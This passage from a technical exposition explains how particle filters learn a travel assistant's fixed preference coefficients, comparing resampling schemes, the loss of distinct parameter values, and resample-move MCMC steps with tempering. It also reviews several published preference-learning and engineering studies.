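The count of distinct values also has weaknesses. It stays at 2,000 when one particle holds 97% of the weight, so it is useful only alongside a measure of the weights. It would also be 2,000 if the assistant added a tiny random number to each copy, although the copies would still represent almost the same preferences. No column distinguishes a set that has missed a whole cluster of travellers from a perfect set.

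### Agreement between independent runs

The assistant can also draw several particle sets independently from the prior, update them all on the same answers and compare the results. If two sets estimate the coefficient for changes at −0.1 and −0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, at least one of those standard deviations is far too small. When the exact posterior is narrow, large enough sets agree on the same narrow range. The comparison can therefore distinguish legitimate concentration from both weight degeneracy and impoverishment, and it works for any quantity the assistant needs, including which journey to recommend.

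*Motor Unit Number Estimation via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018) uses the variation between runs to choose the number of particles when comparing models. It starts with 5,000 particles and runs the algorithm three times. If the three estimates of a model's log marginal likelihood (how well the model predicts all the data) differ by one or more, and the model has a posterior probability above 1%, it adds 5,000 particles and repeats the check.

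Separate runs need not take more computation than a single large one. In *Adaptive Sequential Posterior Simulators for Massively Parallel Computing Environments*, Durham and Geweke (2013) divide about 65,000 fixed-parameter particles into 64 groups of 1,024. The grouping lets them estimate the numerical error without extra computation. The travel assistant could do the same on a smaller scale, provided it never copied particles between groups, since the groups would then agree merely because they shared particles.

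Agreement between runs still does not prove accuracy, because all the runs can be wrong in the same way. In the example with 10,000 possible values, three independent sets of 100 particles would all miss the important value 97% of the time, and their weights would then all be equal. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that the difficulty extends to MCMC algorithms that draw every proposal from one fixed distribution, much as the assistant draws its particles from the prior. A diagnostic computed only from such an algorithm's output has a real chance of giving a passing result for both an accurate and an inaccurate simulation. The paper's examples include the R̂ statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them.

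A better test for a missed region uses information from outside the particle set. If the prior is bell-shaped, a standard optimiser can find the posterior's single peak. The assistant can then compare the logarithm of prior times likelihood at the peak with its value at the best particle. For a bell-shaped posterior with six coefficients, a typical draw is about 3 below the peak. If the best of 2,000 particles is 20 below, the whole set has missed the region that holds most of the posterior probability, even if the weights are equal. If the prior has separate clusters of travellers, the optimiser has to start from each cluster, since it may otherwise stop at the wrong peak.

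## Resampling, and why it cannot restore lost parameter values

When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, the assistant still scores every answer for all the others, although they contribute almost nothing. The usual response is to resample. The assistant draws N particles from its current set, with replacement and with probabilities given by the weights, and gives each copy weight 1/N. This produces several copies of heavy particles and often eliminates light ones.

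The common resampling schemes are all unbiased, meaning that particle i receives N · W_i copies on average. They differ in how far the actual number of copies can be from this target. For the five weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, the targets are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The number of copies must be whole, so every scheme rounds these targets at random.

### Four schemes on five weights

The five particles' weights, laid end to end, fill a line from 0 to 1. Particle 1 covers 0 to 0.5, particle 2 covers 0.5 to 0.8, particle 3 covers 0.8 to 0.9, particle 4 covers 0.9 to 0.96, and particle 5 covers 0.96 to 1. Choosing a point on the line selects the particle that covers it.

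Multinomial resampling picks five points independently. If they fall at 0.31, 0.72, 0.05, 0.48 and 0.66, the assistant gets three copies of particle 1, two of particle 2 and none of the others. This is not an unlucky draw. All five points fall below 0.8 a third of the time, and all three light particles then vanish together. The scheme even loses particle 1, which has half the weight, in 3% of draws. The average number of distinct values that survive is

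Σ_i [1 − (1 − W_i)^N] = 0.97 + 0.83 + 0.41 + 0.27 + 0.18 ≈ 2.7

Residual resampling first gives each particle the whole-number part of its target, so particle 1 gets two copies and particle 2 gets one. It then draws the remaining two copies multinomially, using the leftover fractions (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) as weights. Each draw picks particle 3 with probability 25%, particle 4 with 15% and particle 5 with 10%. On average, 2.9 distinct values survive.

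Stratified resampling cuts the line into five equal pieces and picks one point at random in each. The first two pieces lie entirely inside particle 1, and the fourth lies inside particle 2. The third piece, from 0.4 to 0.6, is split evenly between particles 1 and 2. The last piece, from 0.8 to 1, belongs to the three light particles, so exactly one of them survives. In this example, stratified resampling therefore always keeps three distinct values.

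Systematic resampling also takes one point from each piece, but a single random number determines all five. The assistant draws a starting point between 0 and 0.2 and adds 0.2 four times. A start of 0.04 gives the points 0.04, 0.24, 0.44, 0.64 and 0.84, so the numbers of copies are 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. With these weights, the only other possible results are 2, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 2, 2, 0, 0, 1.

Suppose again that only particles 4 and 5 imply that the traveller would pay €80 to avoid a change. Before resampling, the assistant puts the probability of this at 10%. Afterwards, rounding restricts it to a multiple of 20%.

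| Scheme | Copies of particle 1 | Average number of distinct values | Standard deviation of the 10% belief after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 0 to 5 | 2.7 | 13 points |
| Residual | 2 to 4 | 2.9 | 12 points |
| Stratified | 2 or 3 | 3 | 10 points |
| Systematic | 2 or 3 | 3 | 10 points |

### What the schemes guarantee

It is no accident that residual and stratified resampling add less noise than multinomial resampling here. For any quantity h(θ), the average over multinomial copies has variance

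(1/N) · [ Σ_i W_i h(θ_i)² − (Σ_i W_i h(θ_i))² ]

Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2005), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, prove that residual and stratified resampling never have a larger variance than multinomial resampling, for any weights and any function h. Residual resampling removes the randomness from the whole-number part of each particle's target number of copies. Stratified resampling removes the part of the variance that comes from points bunching together on one stretch of the line. Neither method always has a lower variance than the other. With targets of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, residual resampling always gives the middle particle one copy, whereas stratified resampling can give it none or two. Using stratified draws for the leftover copies in residual resampling never increases the variance and can reduce it further.

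Systematic resampling has no such guarantee, as the five weights show. A starting point below 0.1 gives particle 1 a third copy and particle 3 its only copy. A starting point above 0.1 leaves particle 1 with two copies and particle 3 with none. If the traveller prefers trains to planes only in particles 1 and 3, resampling moves the assistant's belief in this preference from 60% to either 80% or 40%, a standard deviation of 20 points. Under stratified resampling, the two extra copies are independent and the standard deviation is 14 points.

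Douc and colleagues construct a much worse case, in which the particles alternate along the line between two types and all particles of a type have the same weight. With 2,000 particles and 60% of the weight on the first type, multinomial resampling gives that type 60% of the particles on average, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Systematic resampling gives it 50% four times out of five and 100% the rest of the time, and the variance does not shrink as N grows. They consider such a case rare, and in their simulations the problem went away when they shuffled the particles before resampling. A designer who uses systematic resampling should probably shuffle anyway, since it takes almost no compute.

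Gerber, Chopin and Whiteley (2017), in *Negative association, ordering and convergence of resampling methods*, show that the numbers of copies are negatively associated in the other three schemes but not in systematic resampling. Negative association means, roughly, that if some particles get more than their share, the others tend to get less. Gerber et al. prove that an unbiased scheme converges if it has this property and keeps the numbers of copies close enough to their targets. Convergence here means that the copies represent the same distribution as the weighted particles when N is large. This was the first such proof for stratified resampling. They also construct a sequence of particle sets on which systematic resampling does not converge.

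Douc and colleagues state that stratified resampling always keeps each particle's number of copies within one of its target, whereas Gerber and colleagues use a bound of two. The bound of two is correct. A particle with a target of 0.6 can lie across the border between two pieces of the line, and if the points drawn from both pieces land on it, it gets two copies, 1.4 more than its target.

Gerber and colleagues propose replacing systematic resampling with SSP (Srinivasan sampling process) resampling. It takes two particles at a time and shifts a fraction of a copy from one to the other, in a random direction, until at least one of them has a whole number. With the five targets, it first turns 2.5 and 1.5 into either 3 and 1 or 2 and 2. It then turns 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.8 and 0 with probability 5/8, or 0 and 0.8 with probability 3/8. Finally, it pairs the 0.8 with the last particle's 0.2,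 and one of the two gets a whole copy. For these weights, the result has the same probabilities as stratified resampling. In general, SSP keeps every particle within one copy of its target, as systematic resampling does, and it converges whatever order the particles are in. When the paper appeared, it was an open question whether SSP's variance is always below that of multinomial resampling.

Sorting the particles before resampling can reduce the noise further. With a single coefficient, the assistant can sort them by value before stratified resampling, and for smooth quantities the added variance falls as 1/N² instead of 1/N. With d coefficients, Gerber and colleagues sort the particles along a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through the whole space and tends to keep neighbours together. Their bound on the added variance falls as N^(−(1 + 1/d)), so with six features the exponent is only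 1.17 and most of the advantage is gone. They also tested a filter with 8,192 particles on a moving five-dimensional state. When the filter used each observation to place its particles, unsorted stratified resampling gave a log-likelihood estimate with about 40% more variance than sorted stratified resampling and about 20% more than SSP.

### When the choice of scheme matters

The choice of resampling scheme makes little difference when the weights are very uneven but can matter a lot when they are nearly equal, as Chopin, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out in *On resampling schemes for particle filters with weakly informative observations*. As the weights approach equality, a good scheme should leave almost every particle unchanged, but multinomial and residual resampling do not.

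Suppose that half of 2,000 particles have weights 1% below the average and the other half have weights 1% above it. The assistant uses systematic resampling and puts the lighter half first, as Chopin and colleagues recommend. Every heavier particle survives one round, and each lighter particle survives with probability 0.99, so an average of 1,990 particles survive.

| Scheme | Distinct values left out of 2,000 |
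|---|---|
| Multinomial | 1,264 |
| Residual | 1,629 |
| Stratified | 1,667 |
| Systematic | 1,990 |

Multinomial resampling discards 37% of the values even though the weights hardly differ. Residual resampling keeps every particle whose target number of copies is 1.01, but a target of 0.99 has a whole-number part of zero, so random draws decide whether those particles survive. Stratified resampling loses values because the boundaries between particles gradually move out of alignment with the strata. Systematic resampling loses only ten values, the fewest these weights allow.

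Chopin and colleagues show theoretically that, with the number of particles N fixed and observations becoming less and less informative, systematic and SSP resampling disturb the particle set less often than stratified resampling if the particles are first split around the average weight. These two methods also gave the best filters in their experiments. The split takes time proportional to N, so this improvement adds little computation.

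### Resampling only when the effective sample size is low

An assistant can also avoid needless losses by resampling only when the weights have become uneven. It computes the ESS after every answer and resamples if the ESS has dropped below a threshold, commonly N/2. The five weights have an ESS of 2.8, which is above the N/2 threshold of 2.5, so the assistant would not resample yet.

One reason to delay resampling is that each round adds noise. The 10% belief above was exact, as far as the five particles could represent it, until resampling rounded it to 0% or 20%. Lamberti and colleagues describe this noise as a local extra variance that carries over into later estimates. For the same reason, the assistant should compute any estimate from the weighted particles before resampling them.

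The six-feature assistant with 2,000 particles first resamples after the third answer if each of the first few questions is as informative as possible and concerns a different coefficient. Each of these answers multiplies the ESS by about 0.72, leaving about 1,030 after two answers and 740 after three, which is below the threshold. Later it resamples less often, because one more answer changes a narrow posterior less than a wide one. After sixty answers, a fresh sample from the posterior would lose only about 7% of its ESS per answer, so nine or ten answers would pass between resamplings. Over the sixty answers, an assistant whose particles stayed well spread over the posterior would resample roughly a dozen times rather than after every one.

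The threshold also makes the choice of scheme less important. An assistant that waits for the ESS to halve never resamples nearly equal weights, so it avoids the situation in the last table. Chopin and colleagues do not analyse threshold-triggered resampling, so this is an inference from their general observation about uneven weights. If the traveller's answers carry no information, the weights stay equal, the ESS stays at N, and the assistant keeps all its particles.

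The threshold of N/2 is a convention. A higher threshold triggers resampling more often, so more parameter values are lost at random. A lower one leaves the assistant working for longer with few effective particles. The threshold does not affect how many of the original values lie near the traveller's true θ.

### No scheme creates a new value

In Gerber and colleagues' definition, a resampling scheme takes N weighted points and returns N indices between 1 and N. Each resampled particle therefore copies the value of a particle already in the set. If θ is fixed and nothing else changes the particles, resampling can reduce the number of distinct values but cannot increase it.

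Murray (2013), in *Bayesian State-Space Modelling on High-Performance Hardware Using LibBi*, a paper on a software package for state-space models, explains that resampling depletes the unique values of both states and parameters, but copies of a moving state spread out again at the next time step, whereas copies of a fixed parameter cannot. Three copies of θ = (−1.0, −0.2, −0.2) give the same probability to every future answer, so their weights stay equal and the assistant does three times the computation to evaluate one parameter value.

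Better resampling schemes can't restore lost parameter values, because their guarantees only cover how well the copies represent the weighted particles they were drawn from. A scheme can be unbiased, convergent and low in variance and still reproduce a set in which no particle is near the traveller's true θ.

When θ is fixed and no step creates new values, resampling makes the assistant's estimates worse than plain reweighting would. Let C_i be the number of copies of particle i. After resampling, these copies have a total weight of C_i/N, which equals W_i on average. The next answer multiplies this weight by p(answer | θ_i), just as it would have multiplied W_i. Before normalization, resampling therefore gives the same weights on average as plain reweighting, but with added noise. A vehicle tracker benefits from resampling despite the noise because it then generates new guesses close to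 its best old ones. The travel assistant doesn't benefit until a further step uses the copies, such as the MCMC moves described in the next section.

Resampling can also make a recoverable error permanent. Particle 1 starts with weight 0.5, which is 12.5 times particle 5's weight of 0.04. Three answers that are each three times as likely under particle 5 as under particle 1 would multiply particle 5's relative weight by 27 and put it ahead of particle 1. But particle 5 received no copies in the systematic draw with starting point 0.04, so no later answers can bring it back.

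One small advantage of resampling without new values is that it saves computing time as the set of distinct values shrinks, because the assistant can merge identical copies and evaluate each value only once. Dropping particles with negligible weight would save about as much time with less noise.

### Loss by selection and loss by chance

Parameter values disappear from a resampled set either because they fit the answers poorly (selection) or because they happened not to be drawn (chance), and the two causes need different remedies.

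Chance is easiest to study by itself if the weights are always equal. Suppose that the assistant keeps offering pairs of identical journeys, so the answers contain no information, and yet resamples after every one of them with the multinomial scheme. Let s_t be the probability that a given original value still has at least one copy after t rounds. When N is large, the number of copies that a particle gets in one round approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean one. The value survives t + 1 rounds if at least one of its copies from the first round has descendants after t more, which gives

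s_{t+1} = 1 − exp(−s_t), with s_0 = 1

When s_t is small, the right-hand side is close to s_t − s_t²/2. So 1/s_t grows by about 1/2 per round, which means s_t is close to 2/t and the expected number of original values left is about 2N/t.

| Rounds | Expected number of distinct values left out of 2,000 | 2N/t |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 317 | 400 |
| 60 | 63 | 67 |
| 100 | 39 | 40 |

After a hundred rounds, only about 40 of the 2,000 values remain, although the traveller has revealed nothing. Population geneticists call the same process drift. In a small population, gene variants die out even if none is better than another. After about 4,000 rounds, or 2N, typically only one value would remain.

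The remedies for loss by chance take little computation. When weights are exactly equal, residual, stratified and systematic resampling all keep every particle, and an assistant that resamples only when the ESS falls below a threshold would not resample at all. Resampling less often helps even with multinomial resampling, the worst of the four schemes. With equal weights, it would leave about 270 parameter values after twelve rounds and 63 after sixty.

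Informative answers make the weights uneven, so resampling removes the light particles sooner than it would under equal weights. In the Gaussian calculation for six features, which involves no resampling, sixty answers left an ESS of about ten at best. Even a scheme that never lost a particle by chance would therefore have only a handful of usable values to choose from, and the equal-weight figure of 63 is far too optimistic.

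Resampling should remove values of θ that repeatedly predict the wrong journey. But it does not replace them with new, better values, and improving the resampling scheme or threshold would not change this.

### Two preference learners that resample without new values

Two systems published in 2026 resample particles for a fixed preference vector, but neither printed algorithm includes a step that changes a particle's value. Read literally, both algorithms also resample with multinomial draws.

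Burnat's QUIVER searches for a good engineering design when each test is expensive. At each step, it decides whether to test another design or ask the user a question. The user may have to choose between two designs or say how much one objective would have to change to make them equally good. QUIVER represents the user's preferences with 2,048 particles, each a list of coefficients for three or five objectives, and resamples when the ESS drops below half that number.

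Several features of the main experiments may keep degeneracy mild. QUIVER asked only around 36 preference questions per run. The coefficients must sum to one, so three objectives leave two free coefficients and five leave four. If the prior is uniform, like the distribution from which Burnat drew the simulated users' true preferences, and the posterior is a bell curve well inside the permitted region, then N/ρ gives the effective number of prior draws.

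| Posterior standard deviation of each free coefficient | Three objectives | Five objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 129 | 49 |
| 0.02 | 21 | 1.2 |

With three objectives and a moderately precise posterior, more than a hundred draws keep non-negligible weight, which is probably enough for a recommendation. With five objectives and a precise posterior, hardly any do. Burnat does not report the width of the posterior, so it is unclear which cell of the table applies.

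The risk is greater in longer runs. In a test with a different cost rule, one that lets adjustment questions become more tiring as the user answers more of them, QUIVER asked up to 159 questions. Two comparison methods, each limited to a single type of question, asked between 347 and 400. Ten times as many equally informative questions would divide the standard deviation by about 3.2, which would cut the number of useful draws by a factor of ten with three objectives and a hundred with five.

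On the hardest test problem, both of those comparison methods did worse than QUIVER, with an average regret (the gap in utility between the best possible design and the recommended one) of 3.90, against 2.82. The number of designs each method could test is a simpler explanation than a problem with the particles. At the stated rates, the comparison methods' questions used about 400 of the 500 units in the budget, which left enough to test about 20 designs, while QUIVER could test about 92. The results also come from only five runs, with standard deviations of about 1.4 to 1.5. On the easiest problem, every method had a regret of 0.02 or less, including one that learned no preferences, so that problem could not have revealed a poor particle set.

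QUIVER measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the particle weights, which would not reveal a loss of distinct parameter values. Its 2,048 particles have an entropy of log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits when their weights are equal. In the algorithm as printed, the entropy therefore returns to 11 bits after every resampling, whether the particles hold 2,048 distinct values or twelve. If the entropy were computed over distinct values instead, twelve values with equal shares would give only 3.6 bits. Burnat lists the final entropy among the performance measures but gives no figures for it.

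This flaw does limited harm to the choice of questions. QUIVER scores a question by the expected fall in entropy, and copies of the same value gain or lose weight together, so the entropy they add before the answer cancels, on average, with the entropy they add afterwards. The score is correct for the distinct values that remain, but it cannot account for the lost ones.

Fukuda and Inoue face a harder case. They estimate how likely a population is to choose each of seven products, which leaves six free parameters, and they use 2,000 particles over 100 steps. Their algorithm has no threshold and resamples after every question that gets an answer. If people answered all 100 questions, chance alone would leave about 40 of the 2,000 original values. If they answered half, about 75 would remain, and in both cases informative answers would leave fewer.

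The comparison covers four ways of choosing the next question. One picks it at random, and another maximises the expected information gain. The other two maximise an "effective" gain, which is the information gain multiplied by the estimated probability that people will answer. One of these two searches all 120 possible questions, and the other searches only about two thirds of them.

| Method | Final squared error |
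|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.01304 |
| Information gain | 0.01519 |
| Effective gain, full search | 0.01192 |
| Effective gain, partial search | 0.01171 |

Choosing the most informative questions gave a larger error than choosing at random. Weight degeneracy could cause this, since informative answers concentrate the weight on fewer particles faster. But people may tend to leave the most informative questions unanswered, which would explain the result equally well. Fukuda and Inoue designed the effective gain to deal with this second problem. They don't state how many runs each figure is based on, so the difference may also be partly noise.

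A rough calculation shows that the particles could contribute to the reported errors. If the 2,000 initial values are spread evenly over all possible preference vectors, the average squared distance from the truth to the closest one is about 0.006 or more. An estimate based on a single surviving value could hardly do better than that, and 0.006 is about half of the reported errors. However, asking 100 people to choose among all seven products and counting their answers would give a squared error of about 0.008. The reported errors are therefore also about what one would expect from a limited number of answers to narrower questions, even with a perfect posterior.

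Neither paper reports how many distinct particles remained at the end of a run. The loss of values follows from the printed algorithms, but the published results don't show that it caused an error in either system. Counting the distinct values after each round would take one extra line of code and largely settle whether it did.

Both papers use particle filters to save computing time, but either system probably has time for an extra step that gives copied particles new parameter values. Fukuda and Inoue's full run of 100 steps took 2.76 seconds with the slower search, much less time than people need to answer 100 questions. Burnat estimates that each decision takes about 100,000 simple operations and calls this negligible compared with the cost of testing a design.

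## MCMC moves that create new parameter values

New parameter values are useful only if they come from the posterior. If the assistant added a random number to every resampled particle, the copies would separate, but the particles would spread out further than the traveller's answers justify. A Metropolis–Hastings step, the usual building block of MCMC, proposes a random change to each particle, then accepts or rejects it according to how well the new value fits the prior and all the answers.

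### One Metropolis–Hastings step

For a particle at θ, the assistant draws a proposal θ* from a distribution q(θ → θ*), such as a bell curve centred on θ. It moves the particle to θ* with probability

min{ 1, [p(θ*) · L(θ*) · q(θ* → θ)] / [p(θ) · L(θ) · q(θ → θ*)] }

and otherwise leaves it at θ. Here p is the prior and L is the likelihood of all the answers so far. The integral that makes the exact posterior hard to compute would appear above and below the line, so it cancels. If a step from θ to θ* is as likely as the reverse step, the q terms cancel too.

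Suppose that resampling has produced several copies of particle 1, θ = (−1.0, −0.2, −0.2), after the traveller chose journey A over journey B. The prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each coefficient. One copy proposes (−1.2, −0.3, −0.1). This value is 0.795 times as probable under the prior as the current one, but it gives the traveller's choice a probability of 0.731 instead of 0.690. The copy therefore moves with probability 0.795 × 0.731/0.690 = 0.84. Another copy proposes (−0.4, −0.8, −0.6), which gives the choice a probability of 0.027, and this copy moves with probability 0.04.

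A case with only two values of θ shows why such steps leave the posterior unchanged. Suppose the first value is twice as probable as the second, and 3,000 particles follow the posterior, with 2,000 at the first value and 1,000 at the second. The step proposes the other value for every particle. All 1,000 particles at the second value move, because their acceptance ratio is 2. Particles at the first value have a ratio of one half, so about 1,000 of them move. Roughly equal numbers move in each direction, so the proportions stay about the same.

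The general argument is just as short. Write π(θ) for the posterior density. The rate at which particles travel from θ to θ* is

π(θ) · q(θ → θ*) · (acceptance probability) = min{ π(θ) · q(θ → θ*), π(θ*) · q(θ* → θ) }

Swapping θ and θ* gives the same expression, so the traffic between any two values balances.

An MCMC move can leave the posterior unchanged without creating any new parameter values. A step that rejected every proposal, for example, would do this. How much a move helps depends on the proposals and on how many times the assistant repeats it.

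### Reweight, resample and move

Gilks and Berzuini combined particles with such steps in their 2001 resample-move algorithm. In 2002, Chopin published a version for fixed parameters, called iterated batch importance sampling. According to *An Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Sampler* (Fearnhead and Taylor, 2018), the main difference is that Gilks and Berzuini resampled and moved the particles after every observation, while Chopin noticed that it can be better to only reweight them until the weights degenerate. For the travel assistant, Chopin's version works as follows.

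1. Reweight the particles after each answer as before, and add the answer to a stored history.
2. When the ESS falls below N/2, record how the weighted particles are spread, for use in the proposals, and then resample.
3. Apply one or more Metropolis–Hastings steps to every particle, scoring each proposal against the whole history, and return to reweighting.

*Sequential Bayesian inference for spatio-temporal models of temperature and humidity data* (Lai, Golightly and Boys, 2018) applies the same procedure to hourly sensor readings from five places in North East England, also with a threshold of half.

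With MCMC moves, the benefit of resampling outweighs the noise it adds, because each copy then moves separately through values of θ. The final set can contain values much closer to the traveller's true θ than any in the original draw.

### How far to move, and how often

A good proposal takes large steps in directions that the answers have left open and small steps in directions they have settled. The particles already contain this information. Their covariance matrix Σ records how much each coefficient varies and how the coefficients vary together, and the assistant can draw proposals from a bell curve centred on θ with covariance h²Σ. Lai and colleagues use the common rule

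h² = 2.38² / d

where d is the number of parameters. With six features, h is 0.97, so a proposal changes each coefficient by about one posterior standard deviation.

If the posterior is a bell curve and Σ is right, the acceptance rate has an exact formula. It is the probability that a variable with Student's t distribution and d degrees of freedom lies further than h√d/2 from zero. A similar formula gives the correlation between a coefficient's values before and after one step. For six features, they give:

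| Step size h | Proposals accepted | Correlation between old and new value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.94 |
| 0.97 | 28% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.996 |

A high acceptance rate is therefore not a good sign in itself, because tiny steps are nearly always accepted but barely move the particles. Huge steps are nearly always rejected. The 2.38²/d rule gives an acceptance rate of 32% with three features, 28% with six and about 23% with very many. Fearnhead and Taylor tested whether an algorithm does better if it learns h as it runs, by favouring step sizes that have moved particles far. On six simulated datasets, they found relatively little difference between the learned and the fixed step size for this type of proposal.

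Even with the best step size, a particle's value after one step has a correlation of 0.90 with its starting value. Each copy stays put 72% of the time, so more than half of all pairs of copies are still identical after one step each. After ten steps the correlation is at least 0.36, and it takes more than twenty to bring it below 0.1. Bon, Lee and Drovandi (2021), in *Accelerating Sequential Monte Carlo with Surrogate Likelihoods*, say that a single step is often not enough. Their algorithm tries several step sizes in a pilot run, then keeps moving the particles until the typical particle's squared jumps, measured relative to the spread of the particles, add up to a set threshold. With six features, one step contributes an average of about 0.2 posterior variances per coefficient. The squared difference between two independent posterior draws averages 2 posterior variances per coefficient,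 so a threshold at that level would require about ten steps.

A distance threshold is a safer stopping rule than a count of distinct values. Suppose the assistant stops the MCMC moves as soon as more than half of its 2,000 particles are distinct. In the Gaussian case with six features, an ESS of N/2 leaves about 980 distinct values after multinomial resampling and about 1,220 after systematic resampling, before any particle has moved. One MCMC step is therefore enough to satisfy the rule, even though most particles have not moved.

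### What rereading the history costs

Reweighting after a new answer takes one likelihood evaluation per particle. A proposed θ* has no weight that reflects the earlier answers, so its likelihood must be evaluated on every answer so far. After 600 answers, one proposal for one particle takes 600 evaluations.

Moves become rarer as the history grows, however. The Gaussian formula for the ESS shows how much rarer if the current posterior takes the place of the prior. When all answers are equally informative and the prior no longer matters, r is the number of answers since the last move divided by the number before it. If the new answers leave the posterior's peak where it was, the ESS falls to half when

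( √(1 + 2r) / (1 + r) )^d = 1/2

For six features, r is 0.83, so the history grows by 83% between moves. With one proposal per move, the last move evaluates n answers, the one before it n/1.83, the one before that n/1.83², and so on, for a total of 2.2n evaluations per particle.

That is a best case, because new answers never agree exactly with the old ones. With this disagreement included, the average of m²/τ² in the earlier formula is (1 + r)/r, which multiplies each coefficient's factor by exp(−r/(1 + 2r)). The history then grows by only 14% between moves, and the total rises to 8.2n.

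| Features | Growth between moves, no shift | Total rereading | Growth between moves, typical shift | Total rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 155% | 1.6n | 33% | 4.0n |
| 4 | 118% | 1.8n | 23% | 5.4n |
| 6 | 83% | 2.2n | 14% | 8.2n |
| 12 | 49% | 3.0n | 6% | 17n |

The totals apply just after a move. In either case, the work per particle grows in proportion to n rather than n², because each move takes more computation as n grows, but the gaps between moves widen at the same rate. With six features, going from 600 to 1,200 answers takes only five or six more moves.

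This takes little computation compared with drawing a larger set at the start. With six features and 600 answers, the 250 million fixed particles in the earlier table would require 150 billion evaluations, while 2,000 particles with ten proposals per move require about 100 million. With twelve features, the moves require about 200 million evaluations, whereas the fixed set would need ten trillion particles. In a typical run of Burnat's QUIVER, ten proposals per move would add roughly four million evaluations, which is little computation compared with testing a design.

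Bon and colleagues reduce computing time further when the likelihood is slow to evaluate. A fast approximation screens every proposal, and the algorithm computes the full likelihood only for those that pass. A second acceptance probability corrects for errors in the approximation, so the posterior is still exact. The travel assistant could screen proposals with a bell curve fitted to the likelihood, since the curve takes the same time to evaluate however many answers it summarises.

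### Bringing in a large batch of answers by degrees

MCMC moves depend on a particle set that is still reasonably diverse. Proposals with covariance h²Σ can only combine the differences between existing particles. If resampling leaves three distinct values of θ, every proposal lies in the plane through those values, even if the reward has six features and θ therefore has six dimensions. Moving in every direction would require at least seven distinct values.

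When answers arrive one at a time, the threshold usually triggers a move long before this happens. It does not help if the traveller lets the assistant import sixty past bookings at once. With six features, that many informative choices can give one of 2,000 prior draws most of the weight, and the resampled copies would then have a covariance close to zero.

Tempering avoids the sudden jump. The assistant raises the likelihood of the whole batch to a power q, which starts at zero and ends at one, and treats each value of q as a separate stage:

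π_q(θ) ∝ (posterior before the batch) · L_batch(θ)^q

Each stage of tempering uses the largest power q that keeps the ESS at N/2 or above, then reweights and resamples the particles and applies moves that leave π_q unchanged. Bon and colleagues find q by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. For the sixty bookings, the Gaussian formula gives powers of about 0.04, 0.11, 0.23, 0.45, 0.84 and finally 1. Because the last power is 1, tempering ends with the full likelihood, unlike a method that fixes the power below one.

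In *On off-line and on-line Bayesian filtering for uncertainty quantification of structural deterioration*, Kamariotis, Sardi and colleagues (2022) add tempering to their filters because ten sensors on a beam can make the weights degenerate at the first reading. The drawback, as Fearnhead and Taylor point out, is that every move must evaluate the likelihood of all the observations, including those in the batch. For the imported bookings, each proposal requires 60 evaluations at each stage, which is manageable.

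### Learning a ranking from a stream of people

In the closest published test of these moves on human preferences, *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (Sørensen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) estimates a ranking of items shared by a whole population, using the rankings or pairwise choices of people who arrive one after another. In the Mallows model, a person's own ranking is less probable the further it is from the shared one, and a parameter α sets how quickly the probability falls. Both the shared ranking and α are fixed, so their particles have the same problem as the travel assistant's particles.

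People often rank only some of the items. The likelihood of a partial ranking is a sum over all the ways of completing it, which can be too many to list. Each of the R parameter particles therefore has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses at people's complete rankings. These give an unbiased estimate of the likelihood. When the ESS falls below R/2, the algorithm resamples and then makes at least one round of moves, stopping when more than R/2 particles are distinct or it reaches a limit. If fewer than 20% of proposals are accepted, it doubles the number of inner particles, because noisy likelihood estimates make particles get stuck.

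When people ranked all ten items, the algorithm did not have to guess any part of a ranking. Across 100 simulated datasets with 1,000 people each and a true α of 0.1, its average estimates were close to the MCMC average of 0.100, with a slight downward bias on a single processor core. The four common resampling schemes all took about the same time. On eight cores, the algorithm took 16.5 seconds to produce a posterior after every person, while an ordinary MCMC run took 3.2 seconds to produce only the final one.

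Incomplete data made the task harder. In 30 simulated datasets, each of 200 people stated four preferences between pairs drawn from five items. The true α was 0.3, and the average estimate was 0.308 with MCMC and 0.329 with the particle algorithm. This difference is well beyond the simulation error in the two averages. Both methods used the same answers and model, so the gap is an error in the approximation, which here made people look more consistent with one another than they were.

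Computing time also depended on how much of each ranking was missing. Sørensen and colleagues compared their algorithm with rerunning MCMC after every new person, for up to 90 people. The MCMC time grew roughly with the square of the number of people. With complete rankings, the particle algorithm's time grew almost linearly. When people ranked only their top three of ten items, however, it grew faster than the MCMC time, because the algorithm had to keep doubling the number of inner particles. Resampling became rarer as people were added, in line with Chopin's theorem that the gaps between resampling steps grow geometrically. The travel assistant can compute its likelihood exactly from each answer, so it needs no inner particles and keeps the time saved by rarer moves.

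Sørensen and colleagues warn that counting unique particles can be a misleading way to decide when to stop the moves, and suggest counting distinct values of α instead. In some versions of the model, the population contains several groups with different rankings, or people sometimes state a preference they don't hold. The algorithm draws the group sizes and the error rate directly from their conditional posteriors, without a rejection step, so these values always change. Every particle is therefore unique after one round, even though α and the shared rankings may still be copies of a few values. Counting distinct rankings would be less informative than counting values of α, because five items have only 120 possible rankings and the posterior may rightly concentrate on one of them.

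A travel assistant could have the same problem if it learned a seventh parameter alongside the six coefficients, such as the chance that the traveller taps the wrong button. If it redrew that chance after every answer, all 2,000 particles would be distinct even if they contained only three different values of θ. The assistant should therefore apply its stopping rule to the coefficients alone, and preferably measure how far they have moved.

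### Accuracy on engineering problems with known answers

Human preferences have no known true posterior to check against, so the best evidence on accuracy comes from other fields. Kamariotis and colleagues compare filters for fixed parameters that govern how steel cracks and corrodes. One filter, Chopin's algorithm, proposes new values from a mixture of eight Gaussians fitted to the particles and accepts or rejects them with a Metropolis–Hastings step. Another fits the same mixture but keeps every value it draws. Comparing the two shows the effect of the accept-or-reject step, but not how well resampling without new values would have done.

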